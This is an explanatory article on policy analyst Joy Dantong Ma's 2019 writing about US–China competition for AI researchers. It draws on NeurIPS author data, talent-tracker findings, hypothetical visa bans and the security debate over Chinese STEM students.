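# Joy Dantong Ma on the US–China AI race and the two countries' shared pool of researchers

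## What does Joy Dantong Ma say about the AI race?

Joy Dantong Ma is a policy analyst who wrote about Chinese trade, investment and technology at MacroPolo, a think tank on China's economy, technology and politics. In 2019, as its associate director, she published two short articles on where leading artificial intelligence (AI) researchers come from and where they work. Both relate to the contest between the United States and China to lead in AI, which politicians and journalists call the AI race. Ma told Americans they could keep their lead by staying open to foreign researchers, many of them Chinese. She also regretted that talk of a race makes people count each researcher's move as one country's gain and the other's loss.

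MacroPolo ran from 2017 to 2025, according to Gavekal's *Damien Ma*, a profile of its founding director. It was part of the Paulson Institute, a non-partisan organization in Chicago that former US Treasury Secretary Henry M. Paulson Jr. founded in 2011 to work on US–China relations. Joy Dantong Ma came to AI late. Her MacroPolo author page lists 13 articles from April 2017 to September 2019, most of them on tariffs and Chinese investment. The last, MacroPolo's *Chip on the Shoulder* (2019), is about China's hopes for AI chips. She had left before Damien Ma's *China’s Economic Arrival* (2020), a collection of essays by MacroPolo staff, came out. Its contributor notes describe her as a former associate director who co-led projects on China's AI industry, though her chapter is about the American chip company Qualcomm.

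Her known statements on AI researchers all fall between April and August 2019:

- On April 15 she published MacroPolo's *The AI Race Is Wide Open, If America Remains Open* (2019), which advises the United States to protect its edge by continuing to bring in foreign talent.
- The same month she warned, in Axios' *Most top AI researchers in the U.S. are foreign*, that a sweeping change of policy would drive researchers away.
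- On July 30 she published MacroPolo's *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019), on China's success in training AI researchers and its failure to keep them.
- In August she made her remark about zero-sum thinking in an interview for MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem*.
- On August 21 the journal *Nature* quoted her on American openness and Chinese governance, in an article that readers can also find as Scientific American's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?*.

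No later statement by her on the subject has come to light.

### The terms and the database

Both of Ma's articles count authors at NeurIPS, a leading annual machine-learning conference called NIPS until 2018. Researchers submitted more than 4,800 papers to the 2018 meeting. The conference accepted 1,011, about one in five, and chose only 30 for oral presentation. Elite researchers, as MacroPolo used the term, are those who wrote the oral papers, 113 people in 2018. Top-tier researchers are those who wrote any accepted paper, a group that Ma's July article calls "upper tier". MacroPolo (2020) put the top tier at roughly the top 20% of the field. That figure matches the conference's acceptance rate for papers, so it is better read as a loose label than as a measured rank among researchers.

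The share of researchers who are of Chinese origin depends a good deal on which group is counted. MacroPolo (2019), in an article by one of Ma's colleagues, put it at about 9% for the elite and about 25% for the upper tier. Country of origin here means the country where a researcher earned a first degree. Ma called this a close proxy for nationality, although it counts a Chinese student who goes to college in California as American.

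Decoupling is the deliberate cutting of ties between the American and Chinese technology sectors. Neither of Ma's articles contains the word. The ties relevant to her subject are those that let students and researchers move between the two countries.

Later writers have sometimes confused Ma's work with the better-known Global AI Talent Tracker, which came out in June 2020 and follows NeurIPS authors from their first degree to their current job. Ma wrote in a note to the July article that she had built the database of NeurIPS authors behind her own 2019 analysis. In its press release for the Tracker, the Paulson Institute (2020) named Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee as the Tracker's authors and said that they had built on MacroPolo's analysis from 2018 and 2019. It did not mention Ma. The release includes a warning similar to hers, that America's advantage will disappear if the country closes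 its doors, but that warning comes from Sheehan.

### Staying open to stay ahead

In April Ma accepted the premise of a race and asked how America could keep its edge. She wrote that talent was the one ingredient of AI in which the United States clearly led, and that more than half of the elite researchers at American institutions had come from abroad, with China the largest source. They came to study at universities such as Princeton and MIT or to work at companies such as Google and Microsoft, and most of them stayed. Ma attributed this to America's open economy and society. She concluded that a government that wanted to lead in AI should stay open to foreign researchers. In her view, the first Trump administration had issued an executive order on American leadership in AI but was undermining that goal by making work visas harder to get.

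Ma addressed this argument to people who want to win. She wrote of edges and competitors, and warned that researchers would end up in "the arms of the country's competitors". But she kept some distance from this language, calling China America's "supposed rival" and complaining of a "drumbeat" of rhetoric about a technological cold war.

In the July article, Ma looked at the same movement of people from Beijing's side and still treated it as a competition between the two countries. She described researchers draining away to China's "biggest competitor", blamed the Chinese government for spending on training while neglecting the conditions that would make people stay, and left it to the United States to decide whether to keep them.

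### The zero-sum remark

A few days after the July article, Ma told MIT Technology Review that people had come to see scientists' movements as a "zero-sum game", in which one side can gain only what the other loses, "because of the AI race mentality". She called this very unfortunate. She believed freer movement would strengthen AI research in both countries and help the world agree on standards for AI ethics.

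Ma describes how researchers' movement between the two countries leads to global standards. Many Chinese researchers take a doctorate in the United States, return to China for the first part of their career, and later go back to America. Having worked in both countries, they start to write papers with people in both. This can lead to discussions of best practices, which make global standards easier to create. The reporter quotes Ma on co-authorship and discussion, and paraphrases her on the round trip and global standards.

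Ma's figures give limited support to the idea of a round trip, in which researchers leave China and later return. By her estimate, about three-quarters of the China-educated authors at NeurIPS worked outside China, and she told *Nature* that computer scientists had typically trained in the United States and then stayed. That sounds more like a one-way flow, but a count of current jobs can't show whether someone left and came back. Someone who took a doctorate in Illinois, worked for five years in Beijing and then joined Google is counted simply as having left. MacroPolo's *The Talent*, an unsigned page, offers a little more evidence by following the careers of Microsoft Research Asia's doctoral fellows. Nearly half of the 2009 and 2010 fellows who took their doctorates at Chinese universities had worked overseas after graduating. Other past fellows had founded Chinese AI start-ups or led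 research at Chinese companies and universities. Researchers moved in more than one pattern, but it remains unclear how many left China and came back.

The evidence on citations and co-authorship is less encouraging. In *One Venue, Two Conferences*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that American and Chinese institutions cite each other's NeurIPS papers substantially less than papers from their own region, and that they collaborate less often than American and Western European institutions do. This does not refute Ma, because the study compares institutions, so a paper by a Chinese-born researcher at Google and a colleague at Stanford counts as wholly American. It is also unknown how much wider the gap would be if fewer people moved. But the findings do suggest that researchers' movement alone brings the two sides together slowly.

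The step from discussion to standards is the weakest, because researchers can propose standards but governments and companies have to adopt them. Ma also put standards before collaboration in her remarks to *Nature*, whereas in the other interview she put collaboration first. She told *Nature* that China needs proper governance of AI first, because it allows Chinese researchers and companies to build the trust that foreign users and collaborators depend on. Companies that fail to promise good governance will not get access to global data, she said, so "it's in their interest to play fair". Collaboration and standards could each encourage the other, but if trust has to come first, opening the border to researchers will not be enough to start the process.

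Official bodies had already produced similar principles. Scientific American cites Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher on Chinese AI at Oxford, on the similarity between eight principles that a Chinese governance committee issued in June 2019 and a set that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, had issued a month earlier. Both sets include transparency, for example. The similar wording did not settle what the principles require in practice, and human-rights advocates were then accusing China of using facial recognition to track the Uighurs, a mainly Muslim minority.

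### Do the two arguments fit together?

Ma's April and August positions conflict less than they first appear to. In April Ma seems to urge America to win a race, and in August to deplore the idea of one, but the conflict largely disappears if we separate where researchers work from how much good research is done. A researcher who takes a job in California is not working in Beijing, so one country's gain is the other's loss. But the move can increase the total amount of good research, since people produce more where they have better colleagues and equipment, and published results are open to everyone.

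Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher would produce work worth 10 units a year in the United States and 6 in China, and that 70% of the value of any published work reaches the other country. If the researcher stays in China, China gets 6 and the United States gets 4.2. If the researcher moves, the United States gets 10 and China gets 7. Both countries are better off, but China goes from 1.8 ahead on this researcher's work to 3 behind. China's government should welcome the move if it cares about how much useful research China has, but will see a loss if it cares only about its lead over the United States.

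In this example, China gains only if more than 60% of the value of the researcher's work in America crosses the border. If only half did, China would get 5, less than the 6 it would have had if the researcher had stayed home. Ma's claim that both sides benefit therefore depends on open publication and on real differences in how productive researchers are in each country, and she offered no estimate of either. If the movement of researchers does produce common standards, both sides also benefit from those.

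In April Ma warned that America might turn from a "final destination" for researchers into a "way station" that sends them on to its competitors. In August she praised the career of a researcher who takes an American doctorate and then returns to China for some years, which also makes America a way station. Both arguments support letting researchers in, but they differ on whether the US government should mind when researchers leave, and Ma never said how she would weigh one against the other.

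### The dispute over race language

Many people in Washington would reject the August argument outright. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that President Trump has described staying ahead of China as what counts most in AI. This view has a serious case behind it. China's government announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, so the United States did not invent the contest. Scientists told *Nature* in 2019 that the nations behind the fundamental breakthroughs would probably shape the technology's direction and take most of its benefits. If coming first is worth that much, the lead is the right thing to measure, and research that reaches China from American laboratories is a leak rather than a shared gain. Damien Ma, who is no enthusiast for confrontation, also described China as the only country able to become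 America's peer, and expected clashing political values to undermine cooperation even where the two countries' interests overlap.

Someone who accepts the race view can still accept Joy Dantong Ma's April argument, and arguably has more reason to, because turning away a Chinese researcher who wants to work in America hands that researcher to the rival. But the race view does rule out her relaxed attitude to people going home and much of the collaboration she hoped would follow.

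Other critics of race thinking raise objections that Ma did not make in any of her known remarks, which focused on lost movement and lost standards. The most important is safety. MacroPolo's *What's Next*, an unsigned page from the think tank's ChinAI project, raised the possibility that fiercer US–China competition could speed up the development or deployment of unsafe AI systems. More recently, Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that some former officials favor AI safety talks because the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. These officials accept the competition, which makes their argument much easier to sell in Washington than Ma's hope that both sides could gain from letting researchers come and go.

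Talks of this kind have since begun, by a very different route from the one Ma described. The two governments agreed on a new round at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, and their officials discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, after President Xi's state visit, they announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match in substance, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing still calls it AI. As Berkowitz observed at the time, neither side had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel.

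## How closely are American and Chinese AI research tied together?

The strongest tie between American and Chinese AI research is the large group of researchers who earned their first degree in China and now work in the United States. Ma counted them twice in 2019, and others have since repeated the count with later conferences. Most of the researchers already in the United States have stayed, but fewer seem to be arriving, and a growing share of Chinese researchers work in China.

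### The elite authors of 2018

Ma's April article for MacroPolo examines where the 113 researchers who wrote the 30 oral papers at NeurIPS 2018 worked and where they had earned their first degrees. Sixty-eight of them (60%) worked at American institutions, four times as many as in Canada, which came second. But only 29% of the 113 had gone to college in the United States, and 38 of the 68 at American institutions had come from abroad.

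Ten of the 113 had a first degree from China. Nine of these were already in the United States, and the tenth was about to start graduate school there. Five of the ten had finished their graduate degrees, and all five had stayed in America. Among elite authors from all foreign countries, 87% went to work for an American institution after their doctorate.

Chinese researchers were 9% of the elite. At American institutions, nine of the 68 elite researchers were from China (13%), as were nine of the 38 who were foreign (24%). Axios wrote that "about one in four" of the top researchers were from China, which fits only the foreign group.

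Ma checked every author, so her count has no sampling error, but it is very small. Oral papers averaged about four authors each, so one more paper from a Beijing team could have turned "none of ten in China" into "four of 14". Jeffrey Ding's earlier count of the 2017 oral papers makes it less likely that her result was due to chance. According to MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), he found that 14% of those authors were of Chinese origin and only 1% worked at Chinese institutions.

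### The ten-year estimate

Ma's July article for MacroPolo covers the 15,616 people who had a paper accepted over ten years. About 100 researchers with first degrees from Chinese universities had papers at the 2009 conference, and nearly 1,000 did a decade later. Ma links this growth to the spread of AI beyond Tsinghua and Peking to universities such as Nanjing and Wuhan.

She estimated three numbers from a sample of the authors:

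| Group | Estimate | Margin (95% confidence) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 2,788 | ±10% | about 2,510 to 3,070 |
| Of these, working outside China | 2,054 | ±19% | about 1,660 to 2,440 |
| Of these, working in the United States | 1,712 | ±23% | about 1,320 to 2,110 |

Ma noted that her sample follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a finite list without replacement. If K of the N names on the list have Chinese first degrees, the chance that a sample of n names contains exactly k of them is C(K, k) × C(N−K, n−k) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The researcher knows N, n and k, and can estimate K as N × k/n. If 18 in every 100 sampled authors had Chinese first degrees, the estimate for the whole list would be about 2,800. The standard error is √((N−n)/(N−1)) times the error for draws from an infinite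 population, which makes it a little smaller, and it falls to zero when the sample covers the whole list.

Ma did not give her sample size. A simple random sample of about 1,600 names would produce the 10% margin of error on her first figure, but it would give margins of only about 12% and 13% on the other two, where she reported 19% and 23%. She may have traced current jobs for fewer people than she checked for first degrees.

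The last estimate matters most for the US–China question. If the China-educated group numbered exactly 2,788, then an estimated 61% of it worked in the United States, with a range of 47% to 76%. Ma wrote that "well over half" had ended up in America, which is probably right, though her margin of error extends to slightly less than half. Her claim that most of the group worked outside China is safer, because that range is 60% to 88%.

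### How far to trust these counts

A colleague's May 2019 study for MacroPolo, which covered only the 2018 conference, found that 59% of Chinese top-tier authors worked at American institutions, 33% at Chinese ones and about 9% elsewhere. The 59% is close to Ma's 61%, but it supports her figure only weakly because the sample was small. The study used 69 authors, drawn at random from 1,087 with Chinese surnames, which gives the 59% a margin of error of about 12 points either way. (The 7.8-point margin that MacroPolo printed seems to apply to the share of those authors who were Chinese-born, not to where they worked.) The study also found that 78% of Chinese researchers who had attended American graduate schools stayed to work for American institutions, but that was 11 of just 14 people.

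The colleague also assigned each laboratory to the country where its parent organization has its headquarters. A researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing therefore counted as working at an American institution, which raises the American share. Ma did not say whether she followed the same rule.

Counting researchers by the country of their first degree understates the Chinese share, and the error has probably grown. According to Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership*, Chinese undergraduates in the United States have outnumbered Chinese graduate students since 2014. MacroPolo's May study avoided some of these errors by using the location of an author's high school when known.

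All these figures also come from a single conference, NeurIPS. It is strongest in deep learning, the branch of AI that uses many-layered neural networks. The data exclude engineers who build models at companies without publishing.

### From 2019 to 2022

The Global AI Talent Tracker used the same approach on a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, and MacroPolo repeated it for NeurIPS 2022. The first edition, MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), found that 56% of researchers with first degrees from Chinese universities were in the United States and 34% were in China. Of those who had finished graduate school in America, 88% had stayed and 10% had gone back. MacroPolo also used these data to estimate the effects of visa bans.

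MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found a rather different picture three years later. The table below adds figures that three later publications took from the Tracker: the Brookings article, KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

| Share of researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
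|---|---|---|
| Top tier, first degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| Top tier, first degree from the US | 20% | 18% |
| Top tier, working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Top tier, working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Top tier at US institutions, first degree from China | 27% | 38% |
| Elite, first degree from China | 10% | 26% |

The Chinese share of the elite had been 9% in Ma's count for 2018, so nearly all of this rise came after she wrote.

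Sheehan and Zhuang point out that the 2022 edition does not give the proportion of China-educated researchers who remained in China, but the table allows a rough estimate of the proportion in America. In 2022, 42% of top-tier researchers worked at American institutions, and 38% of those had been educated in China, so China-educated researchers in America made up about 16% of the top tier worldwide. The figure was also about 16% in 2019 (27% of 59%). Over the same period, the share of the top tier educated in China rose from 29% to 47%, so the proportion of China-educated top-tier researchers who worked at American institutions fell from about 55% to about 34%.

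The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022, so 16% of its authors was a much bigger group in 2022. The number of Chinese researchers working in China grew much faster, but this does not mean that large numbers were leaving America. American institutions meanwhile came to depend more on China, and by 2022 they employed about as many top-tier researchers with Chinese first degrees as with American ones.

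Researchers everywhere were moving abroad less. In 2022, 42% of the top tier worked outside the country of their first degree, which MacroPolo described as a fall of 13 points. The first edition's figure for 2019 was 53%, which would make the fall 11 points.

### The researchers who stayed, and the ones who no longer come

Sheehan and Zhuang, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, followed up on the researchers in the Tracker's 2019 sample. Of the 675 researchers, 100 were of Chinese origin and worked at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere. As an estimate for all such researchers, the 87% figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

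Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were still doctoral students or postdocs. The ten who went to China included two company founders, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang date his return to 2023, but The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports that he chose China over American job offers when he finished his doctorate in 2019. Moonshot has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, has ranked alongside leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ten departures in 100 is a low rate, but it doesn't account for how influential individual researchers such as Yang are.

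A 2026 update from the Hoover Institution found nearly the opposite in a different sample, the 356 researchers credited on seven papers by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. More than half had never worked or studied outside China, and most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China. Both findings can be true because each group was selected by where its members worked. Carnegie began with people who were in America in 2019, and Hoover with people who had written papers for a Chinese company. Neither result is the stay rate for all Chinese researchers who study in the United States.

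The evidence on new arrivals is thinner, but most of it suggests a decline. Fortune (2026) reports a Stanford finding that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has dropped 89% since 2017, with much of the fall in the past year, though more still arrive than leave. The 89% figure covers all nationalities, so it doesn't show how much of the decline is among Chinese researchers. A computer science professor at a leading public American university told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking. Sheehan and Zhuang also think more talented Chinese researchers are choosing not to come, though they call their data limited. They mention visa delays, suspicion of Chinese scientists, scarce flights and the much better research jobs now available in China.

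Retention can stay high for years while recruitment weakens. A group of 100 researchers that loses 13 over six years loses a little over two a year, so a few arrivals a year would keep it the same size. But NeurIPS accepted about 23% more papers each year between 2019 and 2022, and at that rate of growth the group would need roughly 25 new members a year to keep its share of the field.

Very few researchers have moved from the United States to China, although China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants over the past two years. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one researcher in China had moved there from the United States, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

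### Where top researchers work now

China has probably overtaken the United States as a workplace for leading AI researchers. The newest count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026 by Damien Ma, MacroPolo's founding director, and Binyi Yang. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that the share of top researchers working in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. Peking and Tsinghua universities lead the study's ranking of workplaces, according to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026). The new figures for 2022 differ from the Tracker's 28% and 42%, so the two sets do not form a single series.

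China had also become the largest contributor of papers at NeurIPS 2025, with Tsinghua the top institution and Google second. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) report this in *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, based on all the accepted papers, which they analyzed for AI World, a project that maps AI research. In a companion article, *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) explain that they counted the separate affiliations on each paper, not first authors' workplaces.

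The method of counting papers can change the result substantially. The South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) compares several methods for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, another leading AI conference. When the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy gave every institution on a paper a full point, mainland China had about 44% and the United States about 32% among the top 50 institutions. When he split one point among all the institutions on each paper, China had 28.1% of the total and the United States 28.3%. If three Chinese universities write one paper together and Stanford writes another alone, the full-point method gives China three points and the United States one, but the split method gives each country one. Limiting the count to 50 institutions may also explain some of the difference. Chinese universities did well under either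 method, but the size of China's lead at NeurIPS 2025 is less certain than its first place suggests.

### Ties other than migration

American and Chinese researchers can also work together without anyone emigrating. The best-known example is Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, Microsoft Research Asia. MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019), by Matt Sheehan, traces the history of ResNet, a technique the laboratory developed in 2015 that let engineers build neural networks with many more layers. All four ResNet authors had trained in mainland China or Hong Kong, and apparently none had lived elsewhere. They published the technique immediately, and the British laboratory DeepMind soon used it in its Go-playing system. One author later joined Facebook in California, two joined the Chinese company Megvii, and the fourth co-founded a Chinese self-driving company. Whether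 ResNet counts as American or Chinese research depends on whether it is classified by the company's headquarters or the laboratory's location.

Investment also linked the two countries. In 2023, MacroPolo researcher AJ Cortese said in The China Project's *Is China winning the AI battle with the U.S.?* that investors were global and that he did not see funding splitting into American and Chinese camps. The Wire China reports that the US government has since curbed private investment in Chinese AI start-ups and restricted some joint research.

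Co-authorship grew quickly until about 2019, but the sources disagree on what followed. The South China Morning Post, citing Stanford, reports about 9,660 joint US–China AI papers in 2021, down from more than 10,000 the year before but still more than any other pair of countries produced. The Emerging Technology Observatory, using a different database, found that joint papers rose by about 3% instead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who examined 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025, describe a peak in collaboration between 2017 and 2021, followed by a split into blocs. Zhang told The Wire China that the US–China partnership itself peaked in 2019.

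Accounting for the growth of the field removes part of the disagreement. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, which covers a range of critical technologies, divides the number of joint papers by the average of the two countries' total output. If joint papers stayed at 10,000 while that average doubled from 50,000 to 100,000, the measure would still fall from 20% to 10%. The decline since 2019 is steeper by this measure than in the raw number of joint papers, although the United States remains China's largest research partner.

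Joint papers are also a poor measure of how much the two countries' research depends on the same people. A Chinese-born professor at Stanford who writes with American colleagues there connects the two systems but does not add to the count of joint papers. *Creating and Connecting US and China Science*, a study of all the sciences in 2018, estimates that China-born researchers living in America contributed to 27% of papers with a US address, and that researchers who had returned from the United States contributed to 38% of papers with a Chinese address. It also found that each group of papers was far larger than the number with addresses in both countries.

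Researchers who move between the two countries can also create joint papers. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, a study of more than 350,000 AI scientists, found that researchers migrate in both directions and keep working with colleagues in the country they left. This supports the first step in the explanation Ma gave MIT Technology Review of how movement could lead to shared standards. It also means that fewer arrivals today could reduce collaboration for years.

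Finished models now connect the two countries as well. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups build on Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, Chinese models that others can download and adapt. These companies can use Chinese research without hiring anyone from China.

In March 2026 the organizers of NeurIPS, the conference behind most of these counts, published rules that appeared to bar any institution under US sanctions, including Huawei. They withdrew the rules four days later, apologized and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. By then the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential state-backed body, had stopped funding scientists' attendance, and it has said it will not count papers at NeurIPS 2026 as academic achievements. A Chinese scientist who had helped run past conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit. A fall in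 the number of Chinese authors at NeurIPS 2026 could therefore reflect the boycott rather than a change in where researchers live or how good their work is.

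## What would decoupling cost each country?

Ma expected the United States to lose researchers both immediately and over many years if it shut out foreign talent. She told Axios that a sweeping change of policy risked an "immediate loss of foreign talent" and would send some of those researchers "right back to China". In the longer term, it would signal to aspiring scientists that America was "not open for business". This later loss is much harder to measure, because it consists of people who never apply rather than people who already have American jobs or places at graduate school. Together, the two losses would turn the country into the "way station" Ma had warned of in April.

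In Ma's account, China was already losing researchers through its own choices. She writes in her July article for MacroPolo that after Beijing named AI a "special discipline" in 2012, dozens of universities set up degree programs and attracted thousands of students. The government put most of its resources into training more people, and much less into giving them reasons to stay. In its 2017 AI plan, it promised to attract leading scientists with special channels and competitive pay, but Ma thought it unclear whether this would reverse the outflow.

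American restrictions could therefore send some of the people China had failed to keep back to China. Zwetsloot reports in *China's Approach to Tech Talent* that Chinese officials see America's continued ability to attract and retain Chinese talent as a serious impediment. In 2019, researchers quoted in *Scientific American* expected China to keep more of its scientists, partly because worsening relations had made the United States less attractive.

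China would also lose places in American doctoral programs and joint work with the people there. A student whom America turned away in 2019 might have stayed in China but learned a good deal less there. Ma is not known to have estimated this loss. Her July estimates count the people who had left China, not what China gained from their training abroad.

### Three hypothetical visa bans

In June 2020, Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee, who wrote the Global AI Talent Tracker, estimated for MacroPolo what the United States would lose under three possible bans. They assumed that everyone affected would go back to the country of their first degree. At the time, the US government was considering whether to suspend Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets foreign students work for one to three years after they graduate. Legislators had also proposed a ban on visas for Chinese graduate students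 in science and engineering.

| Who loses the right to stay | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| All foreign students | Over 60% fewer top-tier students, nearly 20% fewer top-tier researchers overall | China and India receive the most returnees |
| Chinese students only | 32% fewer top-tier students | More than three times as many top-tier students |
| Everyone of Chinese origin who studies or works in America | 29% fewer top-tier researchers | More than twice as many top-tier researchers |

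The first row implies that students made up roughly 30% of America's top-tier researchers. The ban on Chinese students alone would therefore have removed about a tenth of the total.

The third ban has by far the largest effect. Of every 100 top-tier researchers in the world in 2019, about 59 worked in the United States and 10.6 in China, a gap of 48. If 29% of those in the United States, or 17 people, moved to China, the United States would have 42 and China 28. The gap would shrink by 34, to 14, because each move narrows it by two. That is a cut of about 71%, slightly more than the two-thirds that Sheehan and Banerjee reported. The Tracker's other figure for the Chinese share of researchers at American institutions, 27%, gives almost exactly two-thirds.

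The same ban would have done more damage three years later. In the Tracker's 2022 figures, China-educated researchers in America made up about 16% of the top tier worldwide. If all of them had moved to China, America's 14-point lead in its share of that tier would have become an 18-point lead for China.

Not everyone would go home. Of the 13 researchers who had left American institutions in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up, ten were in China. In Stanford research on scientists in all fields, about two-thirds of those who left went to China. If two-thirds of the 17 people in the third scenario went to China and the rest to countries such as Canada, the gap would fall to 20 instead of 14. Assuming that everyone would go home therefore exaggerates China's gain, but America's loss is the same wherever people go. The people in both studies mostly chose to leave. Researchers whom the government expelled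 might be less inclined to return to China, since they had wanted to live abroad.

A bigger difficulty is that many researchers of Chinese origin have become American citizens and no longer need visas, so the third scenario is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. The calculation also leaves out the students who would stop applying, which is Ma's second kind of loss, and any Americans or Indians who might fill the empty places.

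### The security case for restrictions

Someone can accept all these numbers and still favor restrictions if they think a few transfers of important technology could do more harm than the loss of many ordinary researchers. Burke (2021), in *Trump-Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent*, opposes broad restrictions but accepts much of the evidence for this view. He writes that China's government has repeatedly tried to steal American research and has used recruitment programs and researchers linked to the Chinese military for espionage inside the United States.

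The structure of Chinese universities makes the problem harder. Burke cites an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report that identified well over 100 Chinese institutions with noteworthy ties to the military and intelligence services. The report quotes an official Chinese document on the plan to make 98 universities world-class by 2050, which depends on their joining the "civil military fusion system", which moves technology between civilian and military use. American visa officers therefore can't deal with the risk by refusing applicants from a handful of military academies. In AI, the methods students learn for civilian work are often useful for military work too, and customs inspections can't stop them from leaving with that knowledge. A high average stay rate does little to reduce the risk if the few who leave include people as capable as Moonshot AI's Yang Zhilin.

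President Trump acted on this reasoning in May 2020, when he suspended visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers with past or present ties to any institution that supports military-civil fusion. By that fall the State Department had revoked about 1,000 visas under the order. For comparison, 162,000 Chinese students were studying science, technology, engineering and mathematics in the United States in 2018.

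Burke draws the opposite conclusion from the universities' military ties. Since all or nearly all major Chinese universities take part in military-civil fusion, a rule based on institutions could exclude most of the people America wants, whatever each of them has done. The order is also vague, so students may assume they would be refused and universities may hesitate to offer them places. Burke adds that when companies can't hire the specialists they need, they move research abroad, increasingly to China, so a restriction meant to protect American technology can push some of the work there.

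In March 2026 Denis Simon made the broader case for openness in the Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*. He accepts that theft and illicit transfer are real risks. His proposal, "smart openness", would keep education and basic research open by default and screen individual projects in defined sensitive areas, such as advanced chipmaking and military AI. It would also fund the staff universities need for the screening.

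Simon's evidence on the benefits is strong. Of the Chinese students who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019, 83% were still in the United States in 2023. Before the pandemic, Chinese students brought in $12–15 billion a year. He also shows that a broad security campaign can badly miss its target. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that ran from 2018 to 2022, and only 19 included charges of economic espionage or theft of intellectual property. About a third of the cases had led to convictions by 2021. Simon also cites the Stanford research, which found that departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by about 75% after 2018.

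His evidence on AI is thinner. Simon lists 19 scientists who left for jobs in China in 2024–25, and only one is clearly an AI researcher. The others include mathematicians, chemists and biologists. The finding that 87 of 100 Chinese AI researchers had stayed in America suggests that AI research may have been less affected than science as a whole.

Simon claims that restrictions are likely to weaken America more than China, but he doesn't estimate each country's loss or the monetary value of stolen technology. Prosecutors often chose the wrong cases under the China Initiative, but that isn't evidence that espionage was rare. Supporters of a broad ban would need to show that it stops much more theft than project-by-project screening, since a ban loses far more researchers.

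On the available evidence, targeted screening looks like the better policy, but it only works if officials can tell sensitive AI research from ordinary research. That is easier for a weapons project than for a general method of training models. One of Ma's colleagues at MacroPolo was less certain than she was about the overall effect of the restrictions. In May 2019, the colleague called it an open question whether they would protect America's advantage in elite research or weaken its ability to attract people.

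### Does China still need American training?

DeepSeek, whose R1 model shook American technology stocks in January 2025, offers a test of how much China would lose. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, examined the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. They looked for each person in OpenAlex, a catalog of research publications, and found past or present workplaces for 201 of them:

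- 111 people (55%) had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions.
- 49 people (24%) had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.
- 15 people (7%) had a current American affiliation.

In the Hoover Institution's June 2026 update, the share with purely Chinese careers was almost the same, at 145 of 271 (54%). The number with American ties had grown to 80, or about 30%.

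These figures may be off in either direction. Zegart and Johnston's list of American affiliations includes Pfizer, a children's hospital and a cancer center, which are unlikely employers for developers of language models, so some of the records probably belong to other people with the same names. Such errors make careers look more international than they were, and the true number of home-trained authors could be higher. But the catalog may also miss time abroad, for example when a student took an American master's degree without publishing. DeepSeek also credits people who label data or work on business and compliance. They made up 47 of the 197 authors on its V3 paper, and they may be less likely than researchers to have studied overseas.

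The most important contributors had more foreign experience than the rest. Zegart and Johnston identified a "Key Team" of 31 people who worked on all five papers. Half of the 28 with known careers had spent time at institutions outside China, and eight had been affiliated with American ones. Authors with American ties had a median of 565 citations, against 249 for all authors. This doesn't prove that American training made them better, since talented students are more likely to win places abroad. But the 55% figure still understates how much DeepSeek relied on foreign universities.

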